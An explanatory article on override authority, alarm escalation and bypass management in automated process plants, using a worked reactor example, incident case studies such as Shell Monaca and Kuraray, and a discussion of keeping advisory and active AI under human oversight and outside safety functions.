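# Human override, alarm escalation and written records in automated industrial plants

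## How automated plants are protected and what their operators do

Refineries, chemical plants, pipelines and many factories run under automatic control. Computers read the instruments and adjust the valves, pumps and heaters. A small crew in a control room monitors them, steps in when the automation does the wrong thing, and responds when it signals trouble. Companies therefore need rules on who may overrule which system, whom to tell when the first person to handle a warning cannot resolve it, and what someone must write down after overruling a machine or deciding that a warning needs no action. AI has added to the work because some plants now have software that warns of faults before any ordinary alarm sounds, and a few let it move the controls.

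Those rules depend on how engineers protect a plant, which they do in layers.

### Layers of protection

Any protective device can fail, so a plant has several, and each acts when the ones before it have not stopped the problem. Control Engineering's *How to keep process facilities safe* lists alarms, automatic safety systems, relief devices, flares, and fire and gas systems among these devices.

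A stirred reactor can illustrate the order in which a plant's protections act. A liquid feed reacts inside it and gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. If the cooling fails, the mixture warms, the reaction speeds up, and the pressure climbs faster and faster. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes such heat-releasing reactions as particularly demanding because the loss of a single service, such as cooling or stirring, may start a runaway. The example below uses illustrative figures for an ordinary arrangement.

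| Pressure | Time after cooling fails, if nothing intervenes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bar | 0 minutes | Normal running |
| 8 bar | 15 minutes | High-pressure alarm sounds |
| 10 bar | 25 minutes | Safety function trips the reactor |
| 12 bar | 30 minutes | Relief valve opens |

In normal operation, the control system keeps the reactor at 6 bar. It measures the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the cooling valve to correct any difference. Companies install control systems mainly for economic reasons, and HSE does not count them as protection. HSE treats a control failure as one of the ways an accident can begin, and does not accept claims that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years.

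The alarm sounds at 8 bar, and the next layer of protection is the operator. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard on the subject, describes an alarm system's task as notifying operators of abnormal conditions and supporting their response. The reactor's operator has ten minutes to check the cooling flow, start the standby pump or cut the feed. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. If a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them, HSE will accept a failure rate as low as one in a hundred, but no lower.

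At 10 bar, the safety function acts without human approval. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) divides such a function into three parts: a sensor, a controller that applies a fixed rule, and the valves or switches that carry out the result. On the reactor, a pressure sensor separate from the one used by the control system sends its reading to a safety controller, which shuts the feed valve and opens an emergency cooling line. A spring can close the feed valve even when the power is out. The emergency cooling needs water and perhaps electricity, and HSE wants those supplies to be as dependable as the rest of the trip.

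The relief valve needs neither electricity nor software. A spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to force it open, then closes it again as the pressure falls. Automation Forum's *Safety measures for a control system* points out that the engineer also has to direct the escaping material into the air if it is harmless, or otherwise to a flare or a holding vessel. If the vessel still leaks or bursts, the remaining protection is emergency response, which consists of gas detectors, fire water, walls that contain spills, evacuation and medical care.

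A rough calculation shows how much protection the layers give together. If the control system fails dangerously once in eleven years and the operator misses one such failure in ten, the pressure reaches 10 bar about once in 110 years. If the trip then fails one time in a hundred, the relief valve has to open about once in 11,000 years. With the trip out of service, the valve has to open about once in 110 years. Multiplying the figures this way is valid only if the layers fail independently, which they don't if they share a sensor or power supply. HSE therefore asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system and of each other.

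### Four acts that are easy to confuse

When the alarm sounds at 8 bar, the operator usually acknowledges it first. Pressing the button silences the horn and shows that someone has seen the alarm, but the pressure keeps rising. An operator who dismisses the alarm has checked the other instruments and decided that it needs no further action, for example because they conclude that the pressure sensor is faulty. Neither action affects the process, but a mistaken dismissal leaves a real fault unattended.

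An override replaces what the automation is doing or recommends with the operator's decision. The operator can make the reactor safer by switching the cooling valve to manual and opening it fully, or less safe by keeping the feed running when the control system would cut it back.

A bypass is an override that temporarily disables a safety function, for instance so that a technician can replace the trip's pressure sensor. The reactor may run exactly as before, with every reading normal, but the trip will not act if the pressure reaches 10 bar. HSE also uses "override" for this, so the word covers actions with very different risks.

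A 1999 explosion at an alumina plant involved both a manual override and a bypassed interlock. *Process Safety Beacon* (2019), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a process in which hot slurry tended to set solid unless steam pressure kept it moving. The pressure control was in manual so that the operator could apply more pressure, and the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, which let the operator exceed the design pressure. Staff had also disabled relief valves because the valves leaked after earlier openings. When an electrical failure cut power to the process but not the steam, a vessel ruptured and 29 people were hurt. If only the pressure control had been overridden, the interlock and relief valves would still have been working. AIChE attributes the loss of all three protections to a site habit of disabling safeguards to keep up production.

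### Where AI enters

The reactor also has an AI monitor, which reads the pressure, temperature, cooling-water flow and stirrer torque and compares their pattern with past operation. (HSE prefers torque to shaft speed because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns.) If the combination is unusual, the monitor alerts the operator, even when each reading is within its limits. It cannot move a valve, and neither the alarm nor the trip depends on it.

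This is anomaly detection, one of the established industrial uses of AI. Another is predictive maintenance, in which a model estimates from operating records when a machine will need repair. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote guidance with counterparts in five other countries that includes a hypothetical example of a system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The agencies place such predictive models close to the process. They say large language models typically work in the business network on data exported from the plant.

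Refineries have begun to bring AI advice into the control room. TotalEnergies ran a pilot on a coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil with heat, at Port Arthur in Texas. According to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), the software predicted dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators acted on at least two of its warnings. That is limited evidence, but the extra minutes matter because a steam dip can trip a compressor and shut the unit down. The software also offered guidance on alarms from more than 300 measurement points, based on past events and the responses to them. The engineers dropped another model, which predicted drum levels with 75% accuracy, because the decision to switch drums also depended on conditions the model did not cover.

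Agents based on language models go further and plan a recovery, which is work operators do today. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators read alarms, procedures, diagrams and trends, then work out how to reach a safe operating mode without a shutdown. In the paper's design, a language model proposes the steps, and a separate checker uses rules or a simulation to approve each one before it reaches the plant.

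*OperAItor* (2026) reports a test of such agents on a simulated plant with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. Without agents, 18 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, at a cost of $399,000. With agents whose actions went through a check, 5 to 8 did, and the agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. The language models were small, so the result probably understates what current models could do, but the test was a simulation and its designers chose the faults.

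### Advisory and active AI

Whether the software can act matters most to the people in the control room. Advisory AI, like the monitor on the reactor, only recommends or warns, while active AI changes the control of the plant itself. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the advice of industrial language models, puts a step between the two, in which the model proposes a specific correction and a person approves it. It also separates the diagnosis from the action. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling and still recommend something that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late.

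AI already controls equipment directly in a few plants. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, put several AI agents in charge of the unit that strips acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and they trained on a simulator first. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases), and operators intervened far less often. A similar system routinely controls two valves at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

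Honeywell (2026) has moved from optimising normal operation to handling abnormal situations, with a live trial at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to Manufacturing Tomorrow, the trial covers a furnace and a gas redistillation unit, operated without human intervention in specific failure scenarios and within set safety limits. These accounts come from vendors or their customers, and are better evidence that the systems run than of how they behave when things go wrong. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Honeywell's Ford (2026) wants companies to specify which actions an AI may only suggest, which it may carry out, and when an operator or the older automation overrules it.

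### Why AI sits above the safety functions

At Fadhili, the agents work through the existing control system, and Yokogawa says the reason is the plant's existing safety functions. This arrangement is normal, and it means that if an agent controls the process badly, a separate device with a fixed rule still stops it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the same principle to an advisory AI that helps operators follow a hydrogen leak. The AI is independent of the safety function, so a fault in the AI cannot disable the protection.

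IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 by how reliable they must be. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the software part of the 2010 edition recommends against AI at every level above the first. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside a safety function only in rare cases, and note that existing functional safety standards do not cover the extra steps it would need, such as preparing training data and watching for drift. A newer document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. A companion volume of worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

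In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) gave language models identical commands in two different situations. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the light beam guarding a machine is clear, and dangerous when someone has interrupted it. No model could reliably tell the cases apart from the command alone, because the two inputs were the same. Once the researchers added the rules and the sensor readings, the best of four small models got both answers right in 13 of 15 pairs and the worst in none. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, because those rules defined the right answers. Larger models would probably do better, but where engineers can write the rule in one line, using a model to interpret it adds ways to fail and has little benefit.

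AI can still cause harm when it is kept out of the safety functions. An active system that controls poorly will push the reactor to its trip more often, and a trip that fails one time in a hundred will fail about once in ten years if it has to act ten times a year. Advisory systems carry risks too, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further errors.

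### The cases left to people

Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave operators the remaining tasks, an arbitrary collection with little support. One of these tasks is to watch for rare faults, but even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Another is to take over when the automation fails. Operators who controlled the process by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and perhaps less practice than the job needs.

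Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within seconds must be handled automatically, not by the operator, and that a plant should not be built if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Operators handle slower faults, which are often harder to interpret. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

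Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose scale gradually blocks the reactor's cooling-water line over several weeks. The control system opens the valve a little further each day, which keeps temperature and pressure on target. The AI monitor may detect that the flow is low for that valve position and send an alert, but the pressure is still 6 bar at that point, and the operator may have seen similar alerts with no problem following. Once the valve is fully open, the pressure starts to climb. An operator who waits for the alarm at 8 bar then has about ten minutes to understand the fault.

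## Who may override an automated system, and when

Companies need to decide in advance who may override each automated action, because an operator with ten minutes to understand a fault has no time to find out what they may do about it. A table of override authority is a compact way to record these decisions.

### Building the table

Engineers and operators first list the valves the automation adjusts on its own, the trips it carries out and the warnings it gives. They then consider each action in both directions, because a rule that suits opening a reactor's cooling valve would not suit closing it. For each direction, they decide who may override the automation, what state the plant must be in, when the override ends and whether anyone else has to agree.

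This work fits naturally into the hazard study. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) notes that IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants, requires engineers to include the operator's role when they design, analyse and validate those systems. The article also distinguishes planned operator actions, such as adjusting a valve according to a procedure, from interventions, which are reactions to an alarm or a deviation. Planned overrides can go through a slow approval. If a technician needs the cooling valve in manual on Thursday, the supervisor can study the request on Wednesday, but an operator reacting to an alarm may have only a few minutes.

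A table for the reactor might look like this. The limits are examples, and a real site would take its own from its hazard study.

| Automated action | Override | Direction | Who may decide | Conditions and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system sets the cooling valve | Open the valve further | Safer | Any control-room operator | None; supervisor reviews it at the end of the shift |
| Control system sets the cooling valve | Hold the valve further closed | Less safe | Operator, with the shift supervisor's approval | Pressure steady and below 7 bar; 30 minutes |
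| Control system cuts back the feed as the mixture warms | Keep the feed running | Less safe | Operator, with the shift supervisor's approval | Second instrument confirms the cooling flow; 15 minutes |
| Control system keeps the reactor running | Press the stop button, which shuts the feed and opens the emergency cooling | Safer | Anyone on site | None |
| Safety function holds the reactor shut down after a trip | Restart | Less safe | Shift supervisor, with a process engineer's approval | Cause found and corrected; pressure at or below 6 bar |
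| Safety function trips the reactor at 10 bar | Bypass the trip | Less safe | Only the people named on a bypass permit | As the permit states |
| Relief valve opens at 12 bar | None | – | Nobody | – |

Overrides have time limits because they often stay in place after the reason for them has ended. An operator who holds a cooling valve partly closed to help a cold batch warm up may go home with the valve still in manual, and the next operator may assume the control system is regulating the temperature. When the limit expires, a warning is usually better than a silent return to automatic control, which might move the valve suddenly.

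Software can enforce much of the table, for example by requiring the supervisor's login before the cooling valve will close in manual, but it cannot make the supervisor think about the request. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies a framework for human oversight to a hiring system and identifies a risk that neither of the two people formally in charge would take responsibility. On the reactor, the supervisor should therefore check something the operator has not, such as a flow gauge in the plant, and should be free to refuse without being held responsible for the lost production.

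### Stopping and carrying on

Everyone in the table may make the reactor safer without asking permission. Many companies apply the same rule to all work on a site and call it stop-work authority. Any employee or contractor who believes a job is dangerous may halt it at once, without being punished if they turn out to be wrong. Someone out in the plant may have no access to the controls, so the rule also requires emergency buttons within reach and control room operators who will stop the unit before asking for reasons.

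Operators on Shell's Penguins production vessel in the North Sea stopped at once in April 2025, when 95.3 kg of hydrocarbon gas escaped. The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change ‘unsuitable’ North Sea platform design* (2026) reports that the release could have caused a fire or explosion, and that inspectors later found the plant's design unsuitable. People do not always use their authority to stop. Workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, did not use it before the September 2022 fire, in which two employees died (Insurance Journal, 2024).

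One reason to require a supervisor's approval for keeping a reactor running, but not for stopping it, is that a mistaken stop does less harm. An operator who stops a healthy reactor loses production, while one who keeps a failing reactor running may destroy the vessel and kill people nearby. Another reason is that the supervisor may not answer the phone. In that case, a request to keep the feed running lapses and the automation takes the reactor to its safe state. If stopping also required a call, the reactor would keep heating up while the phone went unanswered.

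Managers can fairly object that stops are expensive and sometimes dangerous. A stop cost about $22,000 on average in the *OperAItor* simulation, and stopping a large refinery unit can cost far more. If a stop costs $1 million and the accident it might prevent costs $100 million, stopping makes financial sense only when the chance of that accident is above one in a hundred, and many worrying readings indicate a smaller chance than that. Stopping and restarting also involve heating, cooling and valve sequences that the crew rarely practises, so a needless stop exposes workers to hazards they would not face during steady running.

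This argument supports making stops rarer and gentler more strongly than it supports making people ask first. The calculation leaves out deaths, and a worker standing beside a leak cannot tell whether the odds are one in fifty or one in five hundred. A company can give operators intermediate steps, such as halving the feed, and can use each needless stop to improve its instruments and training. If it reprimands people for needless stops, they will make fewer of them, but they will probably make fewer necessary stops too.

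The danger of stopping matters more when deciding what the stop button does. Cutting the feed makes the reactor safer, but switching off the stirrer or the cooling pump could start a runaway. Even restoring normal conditions can be dangerous. At a resin plant run by Yenkin-Majestic, according to AIHA (2023), an operator added solvent to a kettle of resin while the stirrer was off. Starting the stirrer vaporised the solvent, and the pressure drove hot resin and vapour out through an access hatch before an explosion and fire. A stop button should therefore carry out a sequence that engineers have planned in advance. Before improvising anything else, the operator should get a second opinion if there is time.

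### The time test

Whether the operator has time to act can be calculated. Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harmful event if nothing intervenes. On the reactor, it is 30 minutes if the company counts the opening of the relief valve as the harmful event. The alarm sounds after 15 minutes, so the operator has 10 minutes before the trip acts and 15 before the relief valve opens.

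The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the cause and act. The plant then needs time to respond, because the pressure keeps rising for a while after the standby pump starts. For the operator to prevent the harmful event:

time before the alarm + noticing + diagnosing + acting + plant's response < process safety time

The next table illustrates this with example times, in minutes after the alarm. The approval column shows how much delay a phone call to the supervisor would add.

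| Situation | Notice | Diagnose | Get approval | Act | Plant responds | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at the screen starts the standby pump | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Avoids the trip by 1 minute |
| Operator busy with another unit starts the pump | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Trip acts first; with no trip, 3 minutes to spare before the relief valve opens |
| Busy operator needs approval to start the pump | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 17 | Too late for both |
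| Busy operator presses the stop button | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Stops the reactor 3 minutes before the trip would |

The stop button is quicker mainly because the operator can press it without knowing what is wrong. This is another reason to let people stop the plant without approval, since a supervisor would want a diagnosis first.

A company should run the test under difficult conditions as well as normal ones, including at night with a tired operator and two alarms at once. The plant's response time is probably the hardest figure to get right. A runaway reaction accelerates, so a pump that brings the pressure under control in two minutes at 8 bar may take much longer at 9.5 bar, or may not control it at all.

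An earlier warning gives the operator more time. If the AI monitor detected the loss of cooling at minute 5 and the operator acted on its alert, 20 minutes would remain before the trip, enough for even the 17-minute response.

Some deviations happen too fast for any operator to correct. Suppose the feed valve sticks wide open as the cooling fails, and the pressure rises from 8 to 10 bar in 90 seconds. The plant's response alone takes two minutes, so the decision has to be automatic, and engineers must set the trip's limit low enough for the emergency cooling to take effect in time. In so short a time, an alarm can do little more than start an evacuation. At U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in August 2025, a gas monitor's alarm went off while workers were flushing a valve. *Carbon monoxide, gas alarms triggered before fatal explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton* (Stepler, 2025) reports that an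 order to evacuate followed and that the explosion came less than a minute later.

The decision may have to be automatic even when the operator has an hour to respond. Without an automatic trip, the reactor's relief valve would have to open about once in 110 years, or once in 1,100 years at the lowest operator failure rate HSE accepts. A company that will tolerate this only once in 10,000 years therefore needs the trip.

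### Overriding AI

Active AI makes the time test harder to pass because it can move the controls many times before anyone looks at the screen. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies warn in their December 2025 guidance that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them. They advise companies to limit AI's control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

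Suppose the company lets the reactor's AI adjust the cooling valve. Where an AI updates the control logic, the agencies recommend intervention points, which bring in a person when the plant reaches a safety threshold, an alternative sensor gives a certain reading or the plant's state changes. The AI might adjust the valve without approval while the pressure is between 5.5 and 6.5 bar, but need the operator's approval outside that range or whenever a second temperature sensor disagrees with the first. The company also has to decide what happens while the AI waits for approval. If the ordinary control system takes over the valve in the meantime, the operator's absence does little harm.

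The agencies also want companies to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety falls short. On the reactor, the threshold could be a pressure more than 0.3 bar off target for five minutes. The guidance allows the fallback to be conventional automation or manual control, but manual control is riskier because, as the agencies warn, heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills. Bainbridge saw the same problem in earlier automation.

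The guidance advises companies to specify in the purchase contract when they can disable or enable particular AI features, "with control given to the operator". As this advice concerns vendors, "operator" probably means the company that runs the plant, which still has to authorise its control-room staff to switch the AI off. A sensible rule for the reactor would let any control-room operator switch the AI off at once, but require the supervisor and an engineer to agree before anyone switches it on again. Switching it off is safer than switching it on only if the ordinary controller takes over from the valve's current position without moving it abruptly, so the company should test this handover before relying on it.

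All of this is advice, and the agencies give no figures for the thresholds. In Honeywell's trial at Borouge, units run without human intervention in specific failure scenarios. This is somewhat at odds with the agencies' caution about removing the human, although the trial's fixed safety limits partly serve the same purpose as human oversight.

An operator can do more than accept or reject advice from an AI system. If the monitor reports a low cooling flow, the operator can accept the alert and start the standby pump, or make a smaller change, such as trimming the feed. They can also overrule the alert, have a technician check the flow meter before deciding, switch off the monitor if its sensor has failed, or pass the decision to the supervisor. Gaube and colleagues list similar interventions, including correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining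 or redesigning the system.

The framework divides this work among three groups. Operators deal with single outputs in real time, developers look for problems that build up over days or weeks, and compliance staff enforce regulations and contracts. The division is useful in a control room because an operator can reject a false alert but cannot repair the model that produced it. Unless operators can report false alerts to the developers, they will have to keep rejecting the same ones.

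Authority is only one of the things a person needs to intervene. The framework adds skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. It also includes the effort and cost of intervening and the harm a wrong intervention could do. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Their trials covered hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but none took place in a chemical plant. They showed that people could use the framework to find gaps in an oversight plan, but did not measure whether it prevents accidents.

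### A mistaken command at Monaca

At Shell's chemical plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, an engineer had the authority to operate a furnace's valves but no experience of doing so. The engineer gave the wrong command and the equipment carried it out, causing an explosion on 4 June 2025. AI was not involved.

The plant makes ethylene by heating ethane in seven furnaces, which send flammable "cracked gas" to a quench tower. Shell had closed two motor-operated valves in series between Furnace 5 and the tower to isolate the furnace while carbon deposits were cleaned out. Staff were returning it to service while four other furnaces were producing gas, according to *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026), which recounts the investigation by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). A process control engineer who had never done the task sent a mistaken command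 to open a valve. With both isolation valves open, gas flowed backwards from the tower into the furnace's firebox, where the pilot flames were already lit. The gas ignited six minutes after the command.

By then about 641 pounds (290 kg) of gas had built up, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026). The explosion did not injure anyone, though rescuers had to free a contractor from a lift near the furnace. CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) puts the property damage at $95 million.

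The engineer's screen showed three nearly identical valves whose tags differed only in the last digit. It had no clear labels and no confirmation step. A confirmation would have taken a few seconds, though a bare "Are you sure?" might not have helped, because people soon learn to click through such messages. A more useful message would have stated that the command would connect Furnace 5 to the quench tower while the pilots were lit.

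Shell's own analyses had identified backflow as a potentially fatal explosion risk, and the company relied on 11 controls to prevent it. All 11 were administrative, so they worked only if managers and workers knew the company's rules and followed them. The controls were not independent, because a single gap in training could defeat several of them. If they had been independent and each had failed one time in ten, all 11 would have failed together once in a hundred billion times. *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell’s ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026) reports the CSB's finding that employees lacked adequate training for the operation and were unaware of the applicable safety protocols.

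An override table would probably not have prevented the accident. Shell had assigned the engineer to the job, and the engineer did not intend to override anything, so there was no override for a supervisor to approve. The crew also could not count on correcting the error afterwards, because six minutes is half the time that the busy operator in the reactor example needed, and that operator had been alerted by an alarm. Protection against such a slip has to act before the valve moves, for example with logic that keeps the second valve shut while the pilots are lit.

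The furnace's licensor had provided engineered protection against backflow through a local control panel, but Shell had not set the panel up for use when removing the double isolation. Opening the wrong equipment is a common mistake. Chemical Processing describes two other incidents from 2025 in which workers did so during maintenance, one at a refinery in Martinez, California.

The CSB recommended that Shell give the furnaces an engineered control against backflow in every mode of operation, including maintenance and start-up, when staff do much of the work by hand. It also recommended that Shell look for other hazards in the cracking unit that Shell controls only by administrative means, and use an engineered control or an inherently safer design for any that could cause death, serious injury or substantial damage.

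## Switching off a safety function temporarily

Every safety function has to be taken out of service now and then so that technicians can test or repair it, and it cannot protect the plant during that time. On the example reactor, only the people named on a permit may bypass the 10 bar trip. Under the permit, something else must protect the reactor while the trip is bypassed, and someone must switch the trip back on afterwards.

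### From request to removal

Suppose the trip's pressure sensor has begun to drift, and a technician wants to bypass it and replace it while the reactor runs. The table below matches each step of the bypass to a requirement in IEC 61511, which has changed between editions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003) reproduces the first edition unaltered, and *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) lists what the second edition added. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, quotes clauses on hazard analysis, authorisation and the bypass log without naming an edition. The table treats these as second-edition clauses, which they probably are, because the first edition's chapter on operation has no clause on a bypass log.

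| Step | On the reactor | Requirement in IEC 61511 | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Replace a drifting sensor | Design the system to minimise the need for bypasses while the unit runs | First |
| Risk assessment | Engineer checks what else would stop a pressure rise | Hazard analysis must show that compensating measures reduce the risk enough | Second |
| Compensating measure | A second operator watches another gauge | Provide measures that keep operation safe during the bypass | Second |
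| Authorisation | Shift supervisor and instrument engineer sign, then release the key | Authorise every bypass | Second |
| | | Protect bypass switches with key locks or passwords | First |
| Indication | Banner on the operator's screen | Alert the operator through an alarm, a procedure or both | First |
| Time limit | 4 hours | Define the maximum time in bypass | Second |
| Shift handover | Both operators go through the open bypasses together | Record the status of all bypasses in a log | Second |
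| Restoration and check | Technician tests the new sensor; a second person confirms that the bypass is off | Carry out a proof test after a repair | Second |

The first edition also requires companies to train operators on every bypass switch and on the circumstances in which to use it.

The compensating measure takes the most thought because this job removes the pressure sensor. A bypass normally blocks only the trip's logic, so the operator can still see the pressure reading and hear its alarm. Without the sensor, whoever stands in for the trip needs a gauge with its own connection to the reactor.

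That person also needs exact instructions. In Kenexis' podcast *IEC 61511, Clause 11.8.4 to 11.8.6*, Ed Marszal, an engineer who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, lists what they should cover: which measurement to watch, at what value to act, what to do, and whether a human can do it within the process safety time. On the reactor, the instruction could be to press the stop button at 9 bar without diagnosing the fault or phoning anyone. The pressure reaches 9 bar roughly 20 minutes after the cooling fails. Pressing the button and waiting for the plant to respond takes about 3 minutes, which leaves 7 before the relief valve would open. This works only if the person has no other job during the bypass and the stop button still works. The first edition says that bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown in service.

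A bypass can disable more than its user intended. At a French chemical plant in 2002, a programming error meant that bypassing a low-level alarm also bypassed the high-level alarm. An acid feed valve then opened when it should have stayed shut, and the runaway reaction released a cloud of nitrogen oxides. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* includes the case among 325 accidents up to 2012 that involved automated control or its supervision. The first edition of IEC 61511 requires engineers to test, before the plant starts up, that bypass functions work correctly.

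Before the four hours begin, the technician should confirm that the store has the right model of replacement sensor. Derbyshire notes that companies often assume a repair will take eight hours when it takes far longer, and that the second edition includes an instruction to keep spares for this reason. Marszal points out that the clause on maximum time does not specify what happens if the job overruns. The reactor's permit should specify in advance that when the four hours are up, either the trip is working, the people who signed have approved an extension, or the operator stops the reactor.

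The technician tests the new sensor before taking the trip out of bypass, because a wrong reading would otherwise shut the reactor down. Once the reading agrees with the other gauge, the technician removes the bypass, a second person confirms the removal on the screen, and the supervisor closes the entry in the log. The operator at the gauge stays there until the entry is closed.

### What a bypass costs in protection

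Even three days of bypass a year can easily become the main reason a trip is unavailable when the plant needs it. Three days is about 0.8% of the year, and a good trip fails on less than 1% of the occasions when it is needed.

Let P be the probability that a safety function fails when needed, and f the fraction of the year it spends in bypass. While it is in service it fails with probability P, and while it is in bypass it is certain to fail. Averaged over the year:

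effective failure probability = P(1 − f) + f

Suppose engineers improve the reactor's trip so that it fails one time in 200 (P = 0.005), and the company bypasses it for 72 of the year's 8,760 hours (f = 0.0082). The effective probability of failure is 0.005 × 0.9918 + 0.0082, or about 0.013. The bypass lowers the trip's risk reduction from 200-fold to about 76-fold.

This also lowers the reactor trip's safety integrity level from 2 to 1. Level 1 covers functions that reduce risk 10- to 100-fold, level 2 covers 100- to 1,000-fold, and each higher level is another ten times stronger. Just 44 hours of bypass a year would have been enough to bring the trip to the boundary between the two levels.

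The result depends heavily on what happens during the bypass.

| Use of the trip over a year | Effective failure probability | Risk reduction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in bypass | 0.005 | 200-fold | 2 |
| 72 hours in bypass, nothing in its place | 0.013 | 76-fold | 1 |
| 72 hours in bypass, with a stand-in who fails one time in ten | 0.0058 | 173-fold | 2 |
| 72 hours in bypass, nothing in its place, and dangerous upsets ten times as likely in those hours | 0.081 | 12-fold | 1 |

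A person standing in for the switched-off safety function restores most of the protection if they fail one time in ten, the rate HSE assumes for an operator in a well-designed system. However, the company can't count the same operator as two layers of protection. If the person at the gauge also answers the 8 bar alarm, both layers fail when that person is distracted, so the third row no longer applies.

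The last row of the table matters because the simple formula is valid only if upsets are as likely during a bypass as at any other time. Upsets are probably more likely during a bypass, since people tend to bypass trips during start-ups, repairs and troubleshooting. The French Ministry of Ecology attributes some accidents to the processing part of automated systems, which includes the human supervisors, and more than half of these accidents happened outside normal operation. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but even a factor of two would cut the trip's risk reduction to about 47-fold.

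Seventy-two hours is a common limit for a single repair. According to Marszal, it comes from the working week, since a device that fails at 5.30 on a Friday afternoon can then wait for Monday's day shift. Designers use the figure in their reliability calculations, so a crew that exceeds it invalidates them. Switching the trip off for up to 72 hours per repair is much less harmful than switching it off for 72 hours every year. If the sensor needs such a repair once in ten years, the trip still reduces risk about 172-fold on average, although it gives no protection during the repair.

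### The interlock at Kuraray

At Kuraray's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, an operator turned off a high-pressure interlock while troubleshooting a problem that the crew solved eight minutes later. Nobody turned the interlock back on, and the fire that followed injured 23 workers. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) reconstructs the morning of 19 May 2018 almost minute by minute.

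Kuraray was restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown. Chilled liquid was flowing through the reactor's heat exchanger much earlier in the start-up than usual, and overnight some of the ethylene gas condensed and collected in the reactor as a cold liquid. At about 7:00 a supervisor noticed the low temperature and told the operator to shut off the chilled liquid. The operator did so and began warming the reactor with steam, which turned liquid ethylene back into gas and raised the pressure.

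The crew also could not get methanol to drain from the reactor. While looking for the cause, the operator triggered the interlock by hand at 7:37, which did not help, and at 7:41 turned the interlock's switch to "off". At 7:49 the crew found a closed manual valve and opened it. The methanol began to drain and the start-up continued.

The interlock was designed to shut off the feeds and fully open the chilled-liquid valve at 640 psi (about 44 bar). The pressure reached 640 psi at 9:01. The operator had already stopped the ethylene feed by hand, but the reactor lacked the cooling, which the CSB's timeline suggests would have made a large difference. The interlock had opened the chilled-liquid valve when it was triggered at 7:37. With the valve open, the pressure rose only from 501 to 520 psi between 8:00 and 8:30, even with the steam on. The operator closed the valve at 8:31, and by 8:39 the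 pressure was 569 psi.

The CSB concluded that Kuraray had no effective system for managing disabled interlocks or for making sure they were available before a start-up continued. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, cited the company for not using its existing bypass procedure, and Kuraray settled without admitting a violation. Even a crude time limit on the bypass might have made the crew stop and check the interlock. A one-hour permit issued at 7:41 would have run out at 8:41, twenty minutes before the pressure reached the interlock's limit.

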